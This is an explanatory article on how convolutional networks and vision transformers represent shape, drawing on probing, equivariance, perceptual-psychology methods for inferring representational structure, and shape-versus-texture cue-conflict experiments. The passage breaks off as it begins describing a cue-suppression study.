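# Inferring how vision networks represent shape from tests that transform the image

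## Vision networks and the question of how they represent shape

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes something from it, most often a label such as "duck" or "teapot". Engineers choose the general layout of its arithmetic steps, and a training procedure then adjusts its numerical weights, often many millions of them, until its outputs are right on a large collection of examples. Because engineers do not write the rules the network follows, it may name objects very accurately while it remains unclear how it does so. A person who recognises a duck can also point out that the beak is at the front of the head and that the neck joins the head to the body. Correct labels alone do not show whether a network's internal states contain anything like those parts and relations.

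One way to find out how vision networks represent shape comes from perceptual psychology, which faces a similar difficulty with human observers. In a transformation test, the researcher changes an image in one controlled way, such as by blurring it or swapping its parts, and records how the responses change. Researchers use these tests to study representational structure, meaning the parts of a representation and how they combine. Philosophers call a representation that is part of a larger one a constituent.

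### How a convolutional network turns pixels into a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the intensity of red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network (CNN) applies filters across this grid, each a small block of weights, say three by three. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Suppose a filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right. The sum is 3 on a patch that is dark (0) in the left two columns and bright (1) in the right, and 0 on an evenly bright patch, so the filter responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the right.

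The network applies the same nine weights at every position, then sets negative sums to zero in a threshold step. The result is a map of where the pattern occurs, called a channel. Each layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and each filter in the next layer runs over all of them together. A "unit" is either one neuron or one whole channel, and researchers can measure its activity for any image.

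Many CNNs also contain pooling steps. In max-pooling, the network passes on only the strongest response among neighbouring positions, so later layers receive an edge's approximate position but not its exact one. In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that alternating filtering and pooling explains much of the success of CNNs, because it makes them tolerant of "nuisance variation", meaning changes of size, position or pose that alter the pixels but not the category. This tolerance is only partial. Buckner also cites evidence that the deepest layers still carry a good deal of readable information about position and pose, so the presence of pooling does not show that a network has lost the arrangement of an object's parts.

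A unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it, grows with depth. If the first two layers use three-by-three filters, a second-layer unit draws on nine first-layer positions and therefore on five by five pixels. With depth, the grid of positions also shrinks and the number of channels grows. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists these sizes for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. One stage has 28 by 28 positions with 512 channels, the next has 14 by 14 with 1,024, and the last has 7 by 7 with 2,048. A final classifier converts the last stage's output into one score per category.

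In the standard account, given by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layers of a vision network represent edges, and later layers represent small arrangements of edges, then parts of familiar objects, then objects as combinations of parts. High labelling accuracy does not establish that a network represents objects this way, since it could reach many of the same labels by counting local features regardless of where they appear in the image.

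### How a vision transformer differs

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture developed for text, to images. The vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, so a 224-by-224 image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a position embedding, a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. The sequence also includes one extra vector, the classification token, whose final state is the input to the classifier.

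The patches exchange information through attention. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each patch's vector. To update one patch, it takes the dot product of that patch's query with every patch's key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The patch's update is the weighted sum of all the values. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel, and a small network then processes each patch separately. Any patch can influence any other in the first layer, whereas a CNN can combine information from distant parts of an image only once the receptive fields have grown large enough.

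A weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so a ViT gets information about how the patches are arranged only from the position embeddings. Without them, the network would give the same label to an image and to a shuffle of its patches. The embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, neighbouring patches had similar embeddings and the pattern of similarities reflected rows and columns. Some heads in the lowest layers drew on most of the image, while others drew mainly on nearby patches.

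The ViT's design required more training data. When the team trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, CNNs of comparable size did better, and the ViT overtook them only with much larger collections. Neither design determines how a trained network handles shape. Pooling may discard the arrangement of features in a CNN, but need not, and a ViT's later layers may or may not use the position information available to them.

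### What the training rewards

Supervised training uses labelled images and adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Self-supervised training needs no labels because it takes its targets from the images themselves. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, tried hiding some patches and training the ViT to predict them. Image-text training uses photographs with captions. It usually adjusts an image network and a text network together so that the vector for a photograph lies close to the vector for its own caption and far from those for other captions.

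None of these objectives is defined in terms of parts or spatial relations. Training favours representing how parts are arranged only as far as this helps with the labels, hidden patches or captions, and any structure in the intermediate layers is a by-product.

### What it means for a network to represent something

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, treat a representation as a function that maps an image to a vector of numbers. In this broad sense, every layer represents every image. It is harder to determine whether a layer represents a particular property, such as whether a bird's beak is above its tail.

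The usual tool is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the network, records the activity vector h at one layer for many images, and trains only the weights W and b of a simple classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict a property of the image. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing anything. When they fitted probes for object category in ResNet-50, the error was 99% on the raw pixels, 51% after the thirteenth block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth and last.

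Successive layers make information about the label easier to read, but they don't add to it, because no layer can contain more information about the label than the pixels it came from. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same picture written out as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information as the photograph, but nobody could read it quickly enough to escape a lion.

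Probe results also need care because a property can be easy to read from activity that no training has shaped. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take a good probe score as a sign of a representation's quality, or of how readable or extractable its information is. None of these shows that the network uses the information. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a high score shows that the property is decodable but leaves open whether the model depends on it, while a low score may mean only that the probe is too simple.

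A stricter sense of "represent" is therefore more useful for questions about shape. In this sense, a network represents a property only if its activity varies with that property and later computation depends on that variation.

Even in the stricter sense, explaining what a network represents can mean answering several different questions. Suppose a network labels a photograph "duck".

- **Which image regions mattered?** A saliency map addresses this by marking how much each region contributed to that output for that photograph.
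- **What does a given unit respond to?** Feature visualisation addresses this by synthesising an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible.
- **How do the parts combine?** The label might depend on the beak and the tail separately, or on where the one lies relative to the other. In the latter case the representation is configural.

A map that highlights a beak and a tail is compatible with either kind of combination, and so is a unit that responds to beaks. Alain and Bengio remark that heat maps of relevant pixels leave the human viewer to judge whether the highlighted region makes sense. That viewer already knows how a duck fits together, and may easily assume that the network does too.

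### Invariance and equivariance

A response to an image can be invariant or equivariant under a transformation of that image. Let x be an image, T a transformation of it and f(x) the response. The response is invariant under T if f(Tx) = f(x) for every image, and equivariant if f(Tx) = T'f(x) for every image, where T' is a fixed rule for changing the response. Invariance is the special case in which T' changes nothing. Duarte (2023), in *Convolutional neural networks*, gives the example of a handwritten letter that moves across the image. Naming the letter is invariant because its name stays the same. Pointing at it is equivariant because the finger has to move the same distance as the letter.

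T' need not resemble T. When an image is rotated by 180 degrees, the vertical-edge filter gives, before the threshold step, the same responses at the rotated positions but with their signs reversed. No such rule exists for a quarter turn, because vertical edges become horizontal and the filter hardly registers them. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) uses a filter of this type to show that a measure which assumes T' in advance can miss real equivariance.

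If f loses no information, some T' always satisfies the definition, because one can recover the image from the response, transform it and apply f again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore require T' to be simple, such as a linear map, and the same T' to work for all images. A group of units can be equivariant even when none of its members is invariant, a distinction that *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) draws. For example, if one unit responds to beaks that point left and another to beaks that point right, mirroring the image swaps their responses.

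Convolution by itself is equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the image border. Whole CNNs generally are not, and *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) describes both their invariance and their equivariance as misconceptions. It cites a finding by Azulay and Weiss that moving an image by a single pixel could severely change the confidence of well-known CNNs. The cause is downsampling. If a row of responses is 0, 5, 0, 0, keeping only the first and third gives 0, 0. If the row shifts one step to the right, the same operation gives 0, 5. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) removed the problem with a different sampling scheme, which made classifications fully consistent under shifts even before training. Training on transformed copies of the images usually moves a standard network closer to equivariance, as Schlesinger and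 colleagues found, but does not guarantee it, so equivariance has to be measured.

### Two toy models and a swap

In a simple example, an image has a top cell and a bottom cell, each of which can hold a beak, hold a tail or be empty. Four inputs describe the image. b1 is 1 if the top cell holds a beak and 0 if not, and b2 is the same for the bottom cell. t1 and t2 record tails in the same way. The counting model computes b1 + b2 + t1 + t2 and accepts the image as a bird if the score reaches 2. The arrangement model computes b1 × t2 and accepts the image if the score is 1.

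| Top cell | Bottom cell | Counting model | Arrangement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| beak | tail | 2, accepts | 1, accepts |
| beak | empty | 1, rejects | 0, rejects |
| empty | tail | 1, rejects | 0, rejects |
| empty | empty | 0, rejects | 0, rejects |
| tail | beak | 2, accepts | 0, rejects |

Suppose that in ordinary images birds always have the beak above the tail, and that every image of anything else has at least one empty cell. Both models then label every ordinary image correctly, so further testing on such images cannot distinguish them. Swapping the two cells of a bird image can, because the counting model still scores 2 while the arrangement model drops to 0.

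The example also shows why a probe could not have established whether a model's score depends on the order of the parts. The swap turns the inputs (b1, b2, t1, t2) into (b2, b1, t2, t1), a fixed exchange, so the input layer is equivariant in both models. A linear probe on that layer could detect with perfect accuracy whether the beak is on top, since b1 alone gives the answer. Yet the counting model's score is invariant under the swap.

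The swap alone cannot distinguish some models. A model that computes (b1 + b2) × (t1 + t2) keeps the same score under the swap, as the counting model does, but it requires both a beak and a tail, while the counting model also accepts two beaks. Replacing the tail with a second beak distinguishes these two. A model that computes b1 + t2 falls from 2 to 0 under the swap, and the arrangement model also falls to 0, but the b1 + t2 model checks each cell separately and adds the results. Removing only the tail halves its score and reduces the arrangement model's score to zero. The researcher needs the scores themselves to tell these two models apart, because with a threshold of 2 the sum b1 + t2 accepts exactly the images that the arrangement model accepts.

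## How structure is inferred from perceptual abilities

Psychologists infer the structure of people's perceptual states by working out what structure would explain what people can and cannot perceive. They have to infer it because they can't read it from a formula, as we can read how the toy models combine beaks and tails. They developed this method for human observers, and it needs some changes before it applies to networks.

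### Systematicity shows only that some structure exists

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought must have constituent structure, because people who can think certain thoughts can also think related ones. They called this property systematicity. For example, nearly anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", as Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) recount in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. If the mind stored each sentence as a single unstructured symbol, a person could easily have one symbol and lack the other. Building both thoughts from the same constituents in different roles would explain why people who can think one can think the other.

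Shape perception seems to be systematic too. In *Mental structures* (2020), the philosopher Kevin Lande points out that someone who can see a mountain ridge with alternating tall and short peaks can also see one with two tall peaks followed by two short ones. Lande adds that people can distinguish far more contours than they are likely to have separate primitive representations for, which also suggests that the visual system builds contour representations from reusable parts.

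Neither observation shows what the parts are. We would expect the visual system to see both ridges if it represents peaks, but also if it represents short edges, or waves of different lengths that add up to the outline. Vegner and colleagues also point out that nobody has clearly defined systematicity for vision, where it need not take the same form as in language. Researchers need more specific evidence to find out which parts a representation has and how they combine.

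### From structure to what can occur together

Lande looks for this evidence in what he calls distributional properties, which are facts about which perceptual states can, cannot or must occur together in a system. His argument has four steps:

1. A complex representation has constituents and a way of combining them, and each way of combining sets requirements that the constituents have to meet.
2. These requirements limit which states can occur together. Suppose that representations of the peaks are constituents of the representation of a ridge, and that a whole of this kind cannot occur without its parts. Then nobody can represent the ridge without representing the peaks.
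3. The structure of a state therefore fixes its distributional properties, other things being equal.
4. If a state lacks the distributional properties that a proposed structure requires, and nothing else accounts for the mismatch, the state does not have that structure.

Strictly, the argument only rules structures out. When the predicted pattern appears, it supports the structure only if that structure explains the pattern better than the alternatives, so the strength of the support depends on which alternatives the researcher has considered.

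### Necessity: masking the curves of an outline

One hypothesis is that the visual system represents an outline's shape by encoding how its segments curve. If so, disrupting the perception of curvature should also disrupt the perception of shape.

Habak, Wilkinson and colleagues (2004), in a study that Lande describes, tested this with lateral masking, an effect in which a similar item nearby makes a target harder to perceive. Observers saw a closed outline with a smaller one inside it and a larger one around it, and judged whether the middle outline differed from a perfect circle. The task became much harder when the bumps and dents of the other two outlines lined up with those of the target, and the masking disappeared when they did not. The effect also depended on how pronounced the curves were.

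Curvature might still be only a cue to shape, a piece of evidence the visual system uses to work the shape out. Lande replies that cues are usually replaceable, since different cues can lead to the same perception. In one condition, Habak and colleagues built the masks from tiny line segments at right angles to the target's contour. The local edges were quite different, but the masking depended on curvature in the same way. Other experiments found that curvature was just as important when patterns of dots or motion defined the shape. Local edges therefore seem to be replaceable in a way that curvature is not.

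The dependence also has to be specific. A blindfold prevents people from seeing shapes and curves, but it also blocks everything else. If curvature representations are constituents, each shape representation should depend on its own set of them.

The claim about constituents is that the shape representation cannot occur without the curvature representations, but the masks only made the shape harder to discriminate. Lande deliberately leaves aside how observations can support claims about what is psychologically impossible. The masking results support the conclusion that curvature matters more than local edges more strongly than they support the conclusion that shape perception is impossible without curvature.

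### Independence: features that vary separately

A visual system that represents shape through curvature might use one variable for a whole curve or separate variables for its width and height. Researchers can investigate this by checking whether width and height vary separately in perception.

The psychologist Wendell Garner pioneered one such method. In one version, people classify rectangles by their proportions as quickly as they can. All the rectangles have the same colour in the baseline condition, while the colour changes at random in the filtering condition. If people are slower or less accurate in the filtering condition, psychologists call this Garner interference. Random changes of colour make the representation of colour noisier. If colour and proportions shared one variable, this noise would also affect the representation of proportions, so a lack of interference suggests that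 the two have separate representations. Interference is less informative, because separate representations can also influence each other.

Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2007) had people adapt to contours shaped like sine waves. In adaptation, looking at one pattern for some time changes how the next one looks. Adapting to curves of different widths but the same height changed the apparent width of a test contour but not its apparent height. Adapting to curves of different heights changed only the apparent height. If the visual system represented each curve by a single number for its proportions, a change in apparent width should have come with a change in apparent height. Gheorghiu and Kingdom concluded that the visual system represents width and height separately.

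The same reasoning applies to the parts of an object. Barenholtz and Feldman (2003) showed people a peanut-shaped figure with two small marks on its outline and asked whether the marks were identical. People were faster and more accurate when both marks lay on the same lobe than when they lay on different lobes, although the marks were equally far apart in both cases. Lande's explanation is that each lobe has its own representation with its own noise, so comparing marks across lobes involves two sources of noise.

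### Joint constraint: triangles that point the same way

An equilateral triangle can appear to point towards any of its three corners. Attneave (1968) observed that as long as people see identical triangles as a group, they see all of them pointing in parallel directions, and if one appears to change direction, the others change with it.

According to Lande, Palmer (1980) found cases in which the orientation of the group did not account well for how the individual triangles appeared. These cases count against the simplest explanation, that the visual system represents one direction for the whole group and nothing about the individual triangles. Lande infers that the group and the individual triangles are represented separately, and that representations of triangles can combine into a representation of a group only if the triangles' directions are parallel. Similar limits on spacing and alignment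 affect which line fragments people can see as one contour.

The triangles show that features can change together without sharing a single representation, because separate representations may have to satisfy a common constraint. To distinguish a shared representation from a shared constraint, a researcher needs a condition without the constraint. A single triangle is such a condition, because people can see it pointing in any of the three directions.

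### Structure that survives movement

When a person walks across a room, the distances and angles between their hands, knees and head change, yet their body seems to keep the same structure. The philosopher E. J. Green calls this structure constancy in *Structure Constancy*. It differs from seeing a tilted coin as round, because only the coin's projection on the retina changes, whereas a walking body changes shape.

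Green explains the constancy by proposing that visual experience represents an object's division into non-overlapping parts, the approximate shape of each part, and the approximate places where the parts join. Experience has to represent these places relative to the parts, because when an arm swings, the elbow moves relative to the viewer but stays at the same end of the upper arm.

Barenholtz and Tarr (2008) tested the idea with unfamiliar shapes. People saw a shape and two altered versions of it, and said which version was more similar to the original. Both versions had a narrow part turned by the same amount, either about its joint with the rest of the shape or about its far end, which moved the joint. People chose the version with the unmoved joint significantly more often, even though the changes to local features were about equal. Since nobody had seen the shapes before, knowledge of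 how particular animals move cannot explain the preference. Green accepts that it is difficult to prove that the division into parts happens in perception and not in a later judgement, but he cites evidence that it affects other perceptual processes, such as whether a grey region looks like a transparent filter.

These findings are a problem for what Green calls view-based codes, which list the positions of corners and other critical points relative to the viewer. Such a list does not specify which points belong to the same part. Without a preferred division into parts, any change to the outline could count as a change in the shape of some part, so the code could not distinguish a bent elbow from a deformed forearm. Green favours a hierarchical description, which has separate entries for the whole and each part, and records how the parts are joined.

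Evidence from a patient, S.M., suggests that an observer can be sensitive to the shapes of an object's parts but miss how they are arranged. S.M. has integrative agnosia, a disorder that impairs the combination of local visual information into a whole. Behrmann and colleagues (2006) found that he could tell objects apart when one part had a different shape, such as a cube instead of an ellipsoid, but not when only the arrangement differed, such as when a cube was on top of a cylinder instead of to its left.

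Experiments on mental imagery also use transformations, but they measure how long people take to respond. In mental rotation, people judge whether two figures at different angles have the same shape, and they take longer when the angle between the figures is larger. In *Perceptual Pluralism*, Quilty-Dunn describes a related experiment by Finke and Pinker (1982). People saw four dots, then an arrow in their place. The farther the arrow was from where a dot had been, the longer people took to say whether it pointed there. Quilty-Dunn explains this by an image-like representation whose parts correspond to parts of the scene, so scanning a longer distance means passing through more parts. Zenon Pylyshyn disagreed, arguing that imagery uses representations that resemble descriptions.

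### Three questions and three rival codes

In *Compositionality in perception* (2024), Lande calls a representation compositional if its content depends wholly on the contents of its constituents and the way they are combined. He asks what the basic constituents of such a representation are, how they combine, and how the content of the whole depends on them. The claim that perception is compositional can't be tested until someone proposes answers to these questions.

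Lande compares six codes for two-dimensional outlines, each of which gives different answers. Three of them show how the answers lead to different predictions.

| | Edge code | Constant-curvature code | Fourier code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constituents** | Short edges with a position, size and orientation | Segments along which the curvature stays constant | The strength and phase of the outline's curvature at each frequency |
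| **Combination** | A sequence around the outline | A sequence around the outline | A sequence from coarse to fine frequencies |
| **Content of the whole** | A shape with these edges in this order | A shape with these segments in this order | The shape that results from adding the components |
| **Prediction** | Disturbing the edges impairs shape perception | Disturbing the curvature impairs shape perception, but disturbing the edges has little effect if the curvature survives | Different frequencies can vary separately, but individual segments cannot |

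The edge code explains people's performance poorly. Lande cites experiments, including work by Baker and Kellman (2018), in which people still discriminated shapes well when the local edges varied but the overall curvature remained. Masking results from Habak and colleagues also favour curvature.

Distinguishing the constant-curvature code from the Fourier code is harder, because both can involve curvature. In a Fourier code, low frequencies describe broad bulges that recur around the outline, and high frequencies describe closely spaced ripples. Each component belongs to the outline as a whole, so adding one small bump changes many components. Bell and colleagues (2009) found that adapting to an outline with widely spaced curves did not stop people from using closely spaced curves to discriminate shapes. Lande takes this as evidence for distinct constituents. On its own, though, the result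 is also consistent with a Fourier code, because widely and closely spaced curves have different frequencies.

Results about individual segments are more useful here. Masking or adapting to one curved segment does not have the same effect on equally curved segments elsewhere on the outline. Cohen and Singh (2007) found that people were more sensitive to changes in an outline's bumps, which are bounded by deep concavities, than to changes in its other segments. Both results are easier to explain if the visual system represents segments separately. Lande still thinks vision probably uses several codes for shape, so evidence for segments in one task does not rule out a Fourier code in another.

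### Whether behaviour can reveal structure at all

Philosophers have also tried to derive structure from the conditions under which a perception is accurate. Wolfgang Schwarz quotes an earlier book by Tyler Burge as deriving the structure of perceptual content from "apriori considerations about perceptual veridicality conditions", and objects that Burge simply stipulates it. In that passage, every perception has a singular element and a general one, which roughly correspond to picking out an object and attributing a property to it. This structure is too general to help choose between an edge code and a curvature code.

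In *Contours of Vision*, Lande argues that accuracy conditions do not determine structure. A representation may be accurate only if there are several lines, yet not have a separate constituent for each line. In *Perception* (2022), Burge bases his account of representational structure on the form, function and capacities of perception as perceptual science describes them, which is closer to Lande's approach.

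Burge, as quoted by Quilty-Dunn, also holds that nobody can visually represent an edge without representing its length, shape and orientation. Quilty-Dunn argues that representations of whole objects are less tightly bound to features. In experiments by Bahrami (2003), people tracked moving objects but often failed to notice that the objects had changed colour or shape, which suggests that people represent an object separately from its features.

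Burge and Lande both treat the formal structure of perceptual states separately from the computations that produce them. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that behavioural data do not allow this separation. A response depends on both a representation and the processes that operate on it, so two theories with different representations can predict the same responses and response times if they also assume different processes. The toy models that added and multiplied b1 and t2 were a simple example, since they accepted the same images.

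The objection is serious for mental imagery. Response times that increase with distance might come from scanning an image, or from a description combined with a process that takes longer when the described distance is greater. Lande accepts that researchers sometimes face real alternatives like these, and mentions the dispute between Pylyshyn and Stephen Kosslyn, who defended mental images.

He denies that the same is true of most distributional evidence, which concerns how different aspects of people's responses vary across conditions. In Gheorghiu and Kingdom's experiment, for example, apparent width could change while apparent height did not. To interpret this result, we must assume that adapting to a feature changes how people later represent it, but we do not need a theory of how adaptation works.

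Assuming a different process would not easily make a rival theory fit the experimental results. Suppose the visual system stored only the ratio of a curve's height to its width, so a curve two units high and four wide had the value 0.5. Adaptation might raise the value to 0.6, but we could not tell from this number alone whether the curve now looked taller or narrower. To reproduce the results, some later process would have to track width and height separately, so the theory would include the separate representations it was meant to avoid.

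This does not refute Anderson's general point, since a sufficiently elaborate process might still reproduce any pattern of responses. Lande claims only that the structures psychologists seriously consider do not generally make the same distributional predictions, even when each is paired with a suitable process. The success of the reply therefore depends on how well researchers know the plausible alternatives.

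### What "other things equal" requires

The inference from abilities to structure can also fail when something other than structure limits what people perceive. For example, people cannot see ultraviolet light because of limits in the eye, rather than limits on which colour representations the visual system can build. Lande recognises two main types of interference: physical limits on the senses, and limits on attention, memory and time.

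Schacter, Cooper and colleagues (1991) showed people drawings of three-dimensional objects, some of which could not exist because their surfaces did not fit together. People later saw the drawings again and judged whether each object was possible. Having seen a drawing before helped them judge possible objects but not impossible ones. Schacter and colleagues concluded, though this is disputed, that the visual system could represent the parts of an impossible object but could not combine them into a representation of the whole, so there was no such representation to store in memory.

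Carrasco and Seamon (1996) argued that the earlier team had not adequately controlled for complexity. They measured complexity by counting visible corners and asking people how complex the figures looked. When possible and impossible figures were matched in complexity, earlier exposure helped equally with both. They suggested that the visual system can represent impossible figures but may lack the time and resources to encode very complex ones.

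A missing ability is therefore evidence about structure only if the researcher has checked for such limits. Likewise, a researcher who keeps a structural theory after its prediction fails needs independent evidence that a limit caused the failure. Carrasco and Seamon had this evidence because they measured complexity directly.

Lande adds that an explanation based on resources may itself rely on structure. In the later study, a figure's apparent complexity was critical, and some theorists think it depends on how many constituents and relations the representation has. If so, saying that a representation is too complex to form assumes that it has a possible structure.

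### Applying the inference to networks

In *Compositionality in perception*, Lande proposes applying the same kinds of tests to deep networks, since it is often unclear whether training has produced compositional representations. Researchers have to distinguish a network's underlying ability (competence) from what it does on a particular task (performance), as they do with people.

Vegner and colleagues describe how test performance can underestimate or overestimate an ability. A distracted or uninterested child may fail a test of whether they understand that hidden objects continue to exist. Some animals passed a test meant to measure whether they understood the relation "same or different" by responding to how varied the items were, without comparing the relations.

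The human limits on acuity and resources have rough equivalents in networks. Input resolution is the closest counterpart to acuity. If software shrinks a photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, a beak that takes up a hundredth of the image's width will be only about two pixels wide. A network that misses a change in the beak's curvature may have received too little detail to detect it.

A network's performance also depends on its training images. A network trained on photographs might do badly with the thin closed outlines that Habak and colleagues used because few of its training images resembled them. Success can be equally hard to interpret, because the supposedly new combination may have appeared in the training data. Vegner and colleagues note that this makes it impossible to judge how well a model generalises when its training data are unknown.

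A third limit is the form the network's response must take. Vegner and colleagues discuss COGS, a test in which language models translate sentences into logical formulas, including sentences that combine familiar words and structures in new ways. Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the format of the formulas without changing their meaning, for instance by removing irrelevant symbols. The same types of model then did much better on new sentence structures, so some of the earlier failures had come from the format. Similarly, a vision network that can only choose among object names may detect that a duck's neck is in the wrong place but have no better answer available than "duck".

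Some methods for studying human vision do not transfer directly to networks. Researchers can show a network an outline surrounded by masks, but a standard network with frozen weights cannot adapt, because its response to an image does not depend on earlier images. It also performs the same sequence of operations on every image of a given size, so it has no response time to compare with a person's. Instead of using adaptation, researchers can silence selected units and check which judgements become worse.

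Anderson's objection concerned researchers who have only behavioural data, so this access to the inside of a network partly answers it. But Lande's reply to Anderson is weaker for networks than for people, because it relies on researchers knowing the plausible alternatives, and training may produce a solution that no psychologist has considered.

One such alternative relaxes the assumption that a whole cannot occur without its parts. Lande distinguishes constituents that must be active whenever the whole is active from latent constituents, which only have to be available from it, and he cites an argument that some neural network models have only the latent kind. In such a network, a researcher might recover a segment's curvature from the overall pattern of activity without finding any units that represent that segment alone. Silencing units might then impair many segments at once, even though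 the representation had latent constituents.

Vegner and colleagues separate behavioural systematicity, which concerns a model's answers, from representational systematicity, which concerns its internal states. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations. Their argument implies that a model that gives systematic answers on a well-designed test has systematic representations, but Vegner and colleagues think that only examining the representations could confirm this. A model that fails the test may lack systematic representations, or may have them but be unable to use them.

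They cite an experiment in which the second possibility seems to have occurred. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on numerical prediction tasks that combined a set of hidden variables in different ways. The researchers could decode these variables from the model's activity, yet the model failed on combinations not covered in training. It succeeded only after they added a second network that took the decoded values as input. The failures alone would not have shown that the model contained this information.

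## Tests that remove cues or set shape against texture

Many transformation tests for networks concern two cues for identifying an object, its shape and its texture. In a conflict test, researchers combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and record which object the answer matches. In a suppression test, they weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy falls. Both tests need only an observer's labels, so researchers can give the same test to people and networks.

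### The cue-conflict experiment

The best-known conflict test comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They wanted to find out whether CNNs recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as the standard account holds, or rely mainly on local textures such as fur. BagNets gave one reason to take the texture explanation seriously, because they showed that a network can do well on ImageNet without relating distant parts of an object. These are modified versions of ResNet-50 whose units each see only a small patch of the image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct ImageNet label among its five best guesses for 70% of images, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

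Silhouettes and line drawings keep an object's shape but remove most of its texture. CNNs recognised them much less often than people did. But these pictures also look quite unlike the training photographs, so the errors might have had little to do with texture. To avoid this problem, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make more natural-looking images in which shape and texture disagreed.

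Style transfer uses the activity of a trained CNN to combine two pictures. For example, it can combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin to make an image with the outline of a cat and the surface of an elephant. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels of the new image so that it produces nearly the same activity as the cat photograph at each position in a chosen layer, and nearly the same Gram matrix as the elephant skin. For two channels i and j, the entry in this matrix is the sum over all positions p of F_i(p) × F_j(p), where F_i(p) is the activity of channel i at position p. Because the sum covers the whole image, the entry measures how strongly two features occur together but not where they occur.

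The team made 1,280 such images from 160 object photographs and 48 textures, in 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. For man-made objects, the texture was often a picture of many of them side by side. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 images and conflicted in the other 1,200. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not favour shape or texture. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

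When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people still showed a substantial preference for shape when asked to ignore the shapes and name the textures.

The CNNs' preference for texture depended on their training. Geirhos and colleagues made a copy of ImageNet in which the styles of randomly chosen paintings replaced the original textures, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this copy followed shape in 81% of the answers that matched either cue, compared with 22% for one trained on the original ImageNet. The BagNet with the smallest patches had the correct label among its top five guesses for only 10% of the new images, which suggests that small patches no longer held enough information.

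### Why shape bias is a relative measure

The percentages above are values of shape bias. If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Suppose a network gives the shape label for 240 of the 1,200 conflict images, the texture label for 360, and some other label for the remaining 600. Its shape bias is 240 / (240 + 360), or 0.40. If a change to the network reduces the texture answers to 60 and leaves the shape answers at 240, the shape bias rises to 240 / (240 + 60), or 0.80, although the network recognises no more shapes. A network that gives the shape label for 12 images and unrelated labels for all the others has a shape bias of 1, the maximum.

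Discarded answers are common. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and CNNs to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs on the conflict images. When all of the networks' labels were allowed, the top-ranked label matched the shape for an average of 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. When only the test's own categories were allowed, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

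Kim and colleagues also stored the weights of several ResNets at decreasing precision, from 32 bits down to 2. As precision fell, the networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their shape bias on the conflict images increased. On separate test images that each contained mainly one cue, the same networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

The human result may also depend partly on how recognisable the cues were. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in conflict images, they agreed fairly well about shapes (0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) but poorly about textures (0.29). People in the earlier study had named nearly all the original texture pictures correctly, so the difficulty seems to come from style transfer. This method defines texture by a CNN's internal statistics, and a surface that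 matches those statistics may be easier for other CNNs to recognise than for people.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the conflict experiment. First, the transferred textures also contain colours and fragments of contour, so a "texture" answer might be a response to local shape. Second, style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category far more of the image than the shape category. Third, people answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

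Geirhos and colleagues had run a control experiment relevant to the second objection, in which they pasted textures inside silhouettes and left the background white. The CNNs' preference for texture became weaker. This result would fit the idea that textured backgrounds had exaggerated the effect. It would also fit the suspicion that style transfer produces textures unusually well suited to CNNs, since the control did not use style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues considered the result harder to interpret because a filled silhouette does not separate shape and texture as cleanly.

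In place of conflict images, Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and suppressed one cue at a time:

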